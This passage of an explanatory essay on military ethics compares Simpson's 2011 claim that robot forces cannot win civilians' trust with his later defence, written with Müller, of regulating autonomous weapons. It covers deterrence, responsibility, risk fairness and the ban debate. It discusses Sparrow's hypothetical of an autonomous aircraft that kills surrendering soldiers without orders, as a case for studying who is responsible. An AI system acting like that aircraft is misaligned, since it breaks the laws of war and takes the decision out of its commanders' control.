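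Lord also argues, against Simpson, that if robots were better than soldiers at some part of the job, civilians might take a refusal to send them as a sign of indifference. This seems right, at least for clearing mines. Lord further suggests that civilians may be unable to tell robots from soldiers if the robots are heavily armoured or come to look and behave like people. But a government that relied on this would be deceiving the people whose trust it wanted, and would be in serious trouble when a bomb exposed one of the robots.

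### Tripwires and drones

Deterrence theorists have long asked whether risking lives makes a promise believable. During the Cold War, the United States kept thousands of soldiers in West Germany who could not have stopped a Soviet invasion. *Deterrence in the Drone Age* (Zegart 2014) explains that their purpose was to die in one, so that their country would have to fight. These "tripwire" forces were meant to convince the Soviet Union of this and to reassure America's allies. The villager is in something like the position of the West Germans, but a robot force has no soldiers whose deaths would commit their country to fight.

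War games support part of this comparison. In one set, American national security practitioners had to respond to the shooting down of a US aircraft, and the organiser varied whether anyone was on board. The results suggest that a government finds it easier to hold back after losing a drone. That restraint may reduce the risk of escalation, but it could also make reinforcements less likely when a village's robot protectors are attacked.

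Zegart nevertheless doubts that costly signals are the most believable. Sending troops shows that a government is willing to start fighting, but not that it is willing to continue, because voters tire of casualties. A threat to use drones can be more credible because the government can afford to keep using them. She put the price of a Reaper drone at about $12 million and the cost of keeping one American service member in Afghanistan at $2.1 million a year.

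Her point also weakens the case for soldiers in the villager's example. Suppose casualties drive even committed governments out of one war in five. After seeing soldiers, the villager should then put the chance that they stay at 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, just below the two thirds she needs. In Afghanistan, for example, the United States and its allies lost thousands of soldiers over twenty years and still left in 2021.

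Zegart later surveyed 259 foreign military officers. Stanford University's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds* reports that she concluded high-cost threats may be less credible than theorists had assumed. She lists three advantages of drones: a government can keep using them through a long conflict, they make precise punishment more certain, and they change the relative costs of war.

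This evidence supports Lord only indirectly. Zegart is concerned with threats, and her case relies partly on advances that she expected would let drones operate in hostile environments. Her question is whether the target of a threat will expect an enemy to keep attacking, whereas the villager needs to know whether a friendly force will keep protecting her, which takes more than the ability to strike from the air. To settle the dispute, someone would have to ask civilians in a conflict how long they expected a robot force to stay, and compare their answers with what they expected of soldiers. Lord rightly says that this is an empirical question and that the answer will vary with people's experience of robots and of the government in question.

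### Robots near civilians, and whose trust armies want

Recent wars have not tested whether civilians would trust a robot army. Ukraine has used ground robots widely, mostly to carry supplies and bring back the wounded, with people steering them from a distance. But Ukraine is defending its own country against an invading army, not fighting a counterinsurgency. Its soldiers are at risk all along the front, so civilians don't need to judge the government's commitment by its use of robots.

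For now the question is mostly a matter of informed opinion. In the US Army War College podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke discuss forces in which AI makes the larger decisions and people carry them out. Henschke expects civilians to distrust an invading army that they believe an AI is directing, even if the army obeys the laws of war. Sparrow, whose work on responsibility Simpson drew on, thinks AI might help to win people over if it led to fewer civilian deaths. But he also imagines asking a soldier at a checkpoint why he is there and hearing that a computer sent him. If Sparrow is right that this would put people off, they want a human being to have had a reason for sending the soldier, not just a human being at the checkpoint.

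Military policy on AI often discusses trust, but little of that discussion concerns people like the villager. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) examines American, British and Australian defence documents and finds that they seek the trust of the personnel who will use the systems, the public at home, and allies. The British Army, for example, wants soldiers to trust the machines, regulators to trust the soldiers, and society to trust the regulators. The Royal Australian Navy does in effect mention foreign civilians when it expects autonomous systems to reduce incidental harm to them, but a force can avoid hurting civilians without giving them any reason to help it. The article argues that this focus on trust draws attention away from the political question of whom the machines will be used against, and why.

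## How the article fits with Simpson's defence of autonomous weapons

Simpson ended the 2011 article by welcoming its conclusion, because governments that have to risk soldiers are more likely to keep war as a last resort. In this case, he wrote, morality and expediency "fortunately" coincide. He and the philosopher Vincent Müller later defended the use of autonomous weapons in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, published online in 2015 and in print in 2016. The two positions are compatible, but they give different weight to the fact that robots keep soldiers out of danger.

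### War as a last resort

The prospect of losing soldiers also deters wars that a government ought to fight. In April 1994, at the start of the Rwandan genocide, Rwandan soldiers killed ten Belgian peacekeepers. Belgium withdrew its remaining troops within two weeks, and the killers went on to murder hundreds of thousands of people. Zack Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu therefore argue that a lower threshold for war can be a good thing, because governments with drones would be readier to protect civilians abroad and better at it. Casualties may even deter rescues more than they deter aggression, because a government that sends troops to save strangers has little of its own at stake. It may leave after ten deaths, whereas a government may accept thousands if it believes its survival or its empire is at stake.

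The just war theorist Jeff McMahan (2012) argues in *Foreword to Killing by Remote Control* that riskless weapons are clearly good when used by people fighting a just war, but that they also make aggression safer because nobody can restrict them to those people. He adds a worry about autonomous weapons in particular. Leaders who wanted an unjust war have usually had to persuade many people to fight it, and some of those people might refuse. With enough robots, a small group could fight such a war without persuading anybody.

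Heather Roff considered robots as an answer to people who ask why their soldiers should die for someone else's cause. In the Carnegie Council's *AI, Military Ethics, & Being Alchemists of Meaning*, Roff recalls deciding that this was a terrible argument, because the people in need of rescue would hear that "you're not really worth human lives." Simpson has a similar worry about how civilians would see a government that sent only machines. This is a good reason to prefer soldiers when they are available, but hardly any were available in Rwanda, and a family hiding from a militia there would presumably have accepted help from machines. Stopping a massacre also requires much less cooperation from civilians than running a district for five years.

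It is hard to establish whether wars happen more often when they are less costly. Walsh and Schulzke, in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, asked whether reducing the cost of conflict encourages war, and survey research has found more public support for force when it puts no soldiers at risk. But people may take the choice of drones as a sign that the fighting would be unusually dangerous for troops. When researchers in a later replication told respondents that the weather had dictated the choice between drones and ground troops, support was the same for both. These experiments measure what the public thinks of an attack, but a government's decision to occupy a country involves much more than public opinion.

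Simpson's claim that morality and expediency coincide also depends on governments knowing that their robots would fail. A government with robots that were excellent in open battle might start a war like the 2003 invasion of Iraq because it looked cheap, and find out afterwards that it needed the population's trust. The robots' weakness would then make the war harder to end without having prevented it.

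### Sparrow's trilemma

Simpson's paper with Müller answers Sparrow's argument about responsibility. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does so knowing that they are surrendering, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should be charged when the aircraft does it.

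He considers three candidates and rejects them all. The designers built the machine to learn from experience, so they could neither predict nor control what it did. The commander sent it into battle but did not order the bombing, and is in the position of an officer whose subordinate disobeys. Punishing the machine makes sense only if it can suffer, and a machine of that complexity would probably be a full moral agent. Sending it to die in a soldier's place would then have no moral advantage, as Simpson also argued in 2011.

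Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons. He thinks we owe it even to our enemies that someone accepts responsibility for the decision to kill them, and that their families are entitled to learn who made it and why. Killing people without this, in his view, treats them "like vermin".

Sparrow compares these robots to child soldiers, who also have too much autonomy for others to be responsible for what they do, but too little to be responsible themselves. Simpson and Müller use the same comparison to argue against him. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in and around Uganda and made them kill, and its leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him are clearly responsible for those killings. Likewise, someone who hands a learner the car keys and stays at home is negligent, even if the learner can almost drive. A government that arms a nearly autonomous robot takes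 on responsibility in the same way.

This seems right about governments that arm a machine they have reason to distrust. It leaves open what to say when a government has tested a robot carefully, the robot works as well as anyone could reasonably ask, and it still kills a child.

### The tolerance level

Simpson and Müller approach that case through ordinary engineering. An engineer must decide how strong a bridge needs to be, and the answer depends on what strength costs, how useful the bridge is, what a collapse would do and who would suffer. Simpson and Müller use the term "tolerance level" for the degree of reliability that law or morality requires.

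Suppose the bridge falls down. If someone drove a 7-ton truck over it despite a 5-ton limit, the driver is to blame. If the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if a once-in-300-years flood caused the collapse, perhaps nobody is to blame, because the money for a stronger bridge would have done more good elsewhere.

A single bad reaction may not show whether a medicine is reliable enough. The malaria drug Mefloquine, for example, sometimes causes hallucinations. If the acceptable rate is one patient in 1,000, one patient's hallucinations don't show whether the drug exceeds that rate until someone has checked how many other patients had them. The company may owe that patient compensation, but it has not necessarily done anything wrong by selling the drug.

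Simpson and Müller divide responsibility for robots in the same way. Public authorities must set a standard and enforce it, engineers must build to it, and commanders must use the robots only in the conditions they were built for. Anyone who fails in their part is to blame for the deaths that follow. There may still be deaths for which nobody is to blame, because a robot might meet the standard and attack, say, one non-combatant for every hundred combatants. The non-combatant had a right not to be attacked. But Simpson and Müller, following the philosopher Judith Thomson, hold that it is sometimes permissible to infringe a right, as when someone diverts a runaway trolley from five workers towards one.

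This does not fully answer Sparrow's case, because his aircraft chose to kill prisoners, which is different from a sensor mistaking a tractor for a tank. Simpson and Müller apply the tolerance level to less autonomous systems, which cannot revise the goals their programmers gave them. For anything closer to a person, they rely on the comparison with child soldiers. So the robots they defend most fully are the ones that Simpson's 2011 article describes as unable to earn trust.

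### Is the risk to civilians fair?

If a tolerance level allows any errors, civilians will die because of them. The obvious complaint is that the army has moved the danger from its own soldiers to people who never agreed to it. Simpson and Müller imagine the world of *The Wind in the Willows* with cars that only Toads own. Moles and Rats get no benefit from the cars but risk being run over, and it seems fair to blame someone every time a Toad hits one of them.

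Simpson and Müller extend an example from the philosopher James Lenman to work out when such a risk is acceptable. In the example, each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are likely if nobody acts. Policies E and F are Lenman's, and Simpson and Müller add G and H.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 1 in 500,000 for all 20 million | 40 |
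| E | 1 in 1 million for all 20 million | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for 1 million people | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for all 20 million | 10 |

F saves nine more lives than E, but it makes one million people five times as likely to die as before, and those people could reasonably refuse it. G distributes its benefits very unequally, but everybody is safer than before, so nobody has that complaint. H would be fairer still, with as few deaths as G and the same risk for everyone. Robots do not make H possible, because a side that sends them removes all danger to its own soldiers while foreign civilians still face some.

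Robots resemble policy G, then, if they make foreign civilians safer too. Simpson and Müller's first condition is that *r*2, a non-combatant's risk of unjust death from a force that includes robots, be lower than *r*1, the same risk from an all-human force. They compare this to a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam adds the danger of a burst, but the villagers are better off if it is less likely to drown them than the floods were. The second condition is that *r*2 be as low as is technologically feasible, so an army may not use robots that are only slightly safer than soldiers if it could have much safer ones.

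The weak point is the choice of *r*1 as the baseline, because it assumes that there is a war. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government with a human army has a 10% chance of starting a war against some country. Robots would halve the danger to each civilian in a war but raise the chance of war to 30%. A civilian's overall risk would then rise by 50%, from 0.1 × *r*1 to 0.3 × 0.5 × *r*1, even though the robots meet the first condition in every war they fight.

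The threshold objection is that weapons which spare a state's own soldiers make it too likely to go to war. Simpson ended the 2011 article with the same worry. Simpson and Müller call the objection "serious" but do not try to answer it, or the related worries that governments could fight without the public's consent and that soldiers could no longer hinder unjust wars by refusing to take part.

Müller does answer it in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, where he argues that autonomous weapons would probably not make war more likely, especially compared with the remote-controlled weapons that armies already have. This is persuasive for aircraft, since a Reaper's pilot is already safe. But a robot force, unlike drones, could occupy a city. It would remove the danger to soldiers from wars of occupation, where that danger now does most to deter governments from fighting.

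### Why the two papers are consistent

The 2011 article is about whether a robot force can win a war among civilians, while the paper with Müller is about whether killings by robots can be permissible. A robot might sink a warship and kill only people it is permissible to kill, without needing anyone's trust. But even a robot patrol that never harms a civilian might get no information about who is planting bombs, because civilians might not trust it enough to tell it.

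The settings differ as well. Simpson and Müller think their conditions are easiest to meet in the air, under water, in space and in nearly uninhabited places. They also give examples from two wars under way when they wrote. In eastern Ukraine, robots could patrol the border and attack Russian armour and artillery, which have distinctive shapes and heat signatures. In Syria and northern Iraq, they could hunt for the pick-up trucks with heavy machine guns that Islamic State favoured. Syria is closer to Simpson's original subject, because the fighters there lived among civilians. Even so, the robots would only destroy trucks in defined areas, and other people would have to win over the townspeople.

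Simpson and Müller admit that insurgents would adapt, and McMahan describes how this could undo the advantage of careful robots. If a machine recognises fighters by certain markers, fighters will get rid of the markers, and the machine will stop shooting at anyone. To make it useful again, the army has to reprogram it to be less careful. A counterinsurgent force identifies unmarked fighters partly by having local people point them out. If Simpson is right that civilians would not help a robot force, its *r*2 would be highest in the wars he wrote about in 2011, and it might fail the first condition there.

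Probability of success connects the two questions more directly. Simpson and Müller state only necessary conditions for using robots justly. A war must still satisfy *jus ad bellum*, which rules out a counterinsurgency that the robots would probably lose, however accurately they shoot. Failure would also affect civilians' safety. If robots halve the danger in each year of fighting but the war lasts three times as long, the villagers face more danger overall.

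The policy advice in Müller and Simpson's *Killer Robots: Regulate, don't ban* (2014) would seldom favour a robot force in a village either. They point out that remotely operated weapons already protect soldiers as well as autonomous ones would. They would allow an autonomous weapon to kill only where there is a compelling military reason for autonomy: the fight is too fast for people, there are too many machines for people to control, or the radio link may fail. A checkpoint outside a clinic rarely meets any of these conditions. Under their rules a human operator would usually decide whether to kill, and a force with human operators is no longer the robot force of the 2011 article.

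### Where they pull apart

The two papers still treat the safety of soldiers differently. "Robots, Trust and War" (2011) treats it as the source of the problem, because it makes civilians lose trust in the force and makes governments less careful about going to war. The paper with Müller treats it as a benefit that an army may fairly take, provided civilians are safer too.

In 2011 Simpson objected to the effects of removing the risk to soldiers. Removing it can be good for soldiers and fair to civilians but still have bad effects on governments. This objection did not rely on the view that killing without risk is wrong in itself. The legal scholar Paul Kahn has defended a view like this, on the ground that soldiers may kill one another only because each is a danger to the other. McMahan replies that this would forbid outsiders to stop a genocide of people who were not fighting back, since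 the outsiders would be in no danger until they stepped in. Simpson and Müller also reject Kahn's view.

The tension is sharper in the 2014 memo, which Müller and Simpson wrote for policymakers. "We can spend treasure, to save blood," they wrote, and they compared failing to develop autonomous weapons to sending infantry into battle without helmets and body armour. They added the qualification "other things equal". In the 2011 article, Simpson argues that other things are not equal in a counterinsurgency, because a government's willingness to risk its soldiers' lives is part of what persuades civilians to help. The memo has no exception for such wars, and policymakers would not learn from it that Simpson thought robots would lose them.

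Simpson and Müller's discussion of the horror of being killed by a machine raises a further difficulty. They suggest that people may feel about it as they do about being hunted by an animal, and might even accept a higher risk of death at human hands. But they expect the feeling to fade. Shoppers disliked self-checkout machines at first and soon got used to them, and few people now think artillery more disrespectful than a bayonet. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) grants that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics have admitted, but maintains that such targeting fails to respect the humanity of the enemy.

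Even if aversion to robots fades, most of the 2011 claim that civilians could not trust them still holds. That claim was about whether trust would be reasonable, and familiarity makes a machine less alarming without giving it a character.

The worry about what robots signal is more open to challenge. Sending machines is insulting partly because it seems to treat the villagers' lives as worth less than a soldier's. If robots also guarded the ministries and schools of the country that sent them, villagers would have less reason to take their arrival that way. But people in the country that builds the robots will probably get used to them first, through machines that deliver parcels or help in hospitals, while the first robot the villagers meet may be one that points a gun at them. Familiarity also doesn't always calm people. Simpson and Müller cite research on the trauma of civilians in Pakistan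 who lived under American drones, and concede that the psychological damage from killer robots might be excessive.

### Regulation instead of a ban

Simpson has consistently argued in public for regulating autonomous weapons, though the standard he sets has risen. In *Killer robot drones are like drugs* (Simpson, February 2014), he responded to the test flight of Taranis, a British prototype, by proposing that governments test and license such weapons as they do medicines. He required robots to obey the laws of war at least as reliably as soldiers, whose record he called "sadly inconsistent". In the memo that November, he and Müller required robots to do better than soldiers. They also wanted an international agency for technical standards, national licensing bodies, and war crimes charges for manufacturers who distributed weapons that fell short.

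They gave a good reason why such rules need outside enforcement. A weapon that shoots at everything that moves still hits the enemy and keeps the soldiers who use it safe, so the country using it has little selfish reason to spend money on protecting foreign civilians.

On 28 July 2015, AI researchers presented an open letter warning that autonomous weapons would become the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow and calling for a ban. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were among the signatories, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Media Coverage on Killer Robots* (2015) lists 1,821 articles about the letter. In *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?*, a reply in *The Daily Telegraph*, Simpson agreed that the world would be better without such weapons, but argued that a country should give them up only if its rivals and enemies will too. He thought this might be possible for expensive systems,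 which few countries can build and whose tests others can observe. He thought it very unlikely for cheap ones that people can make in a basement. Since a swarm of these may be the only defence against another swarm, he also saw no useful line between offensive and defensive weapons.

Simpson's argument is stronger against a ban than for licensing, because someone who builds armed drones in a basement would ignore a licensing rule as readily as a ban. His answer is arms control. He attributes the spread of the Kalashnikov largely to the Soviet Union, which supplied it to insurgents it favoured and whose stocks later leaked out. That suggests governments can do a lot to limit the spread of weapons by controlling what they supply, though this helps less with a weapon that can be built without a factory.

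He was a little more hopeful in the paper with Müller, which uses the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines as evidence that countries can agree to give up a useful weapon. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, which is the kind of gap he worried about in the *Telegraph*.

In February 2024 Simpson lectured on how autonomous weapons test the regulation of new technology, according to Strathmore Business School (2024), and that April he joined the Carnegie Council's *Algorithms of War* (2024), a panel on AI in armed conflict. Governments have moved slowly. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that a UN conference in Geneva agreed in November 2026 only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) explains that Russia had refused the word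 "negotiate". The conference works by consensus, so a single country can block a treaty that most others want. This supports Simpson's doubts about getting rivals to accept a ban, but an international standards agency would need the same rivals to cooperate. In 2014 he and Müller thought it realistic to have the basic structures in place by 2020.
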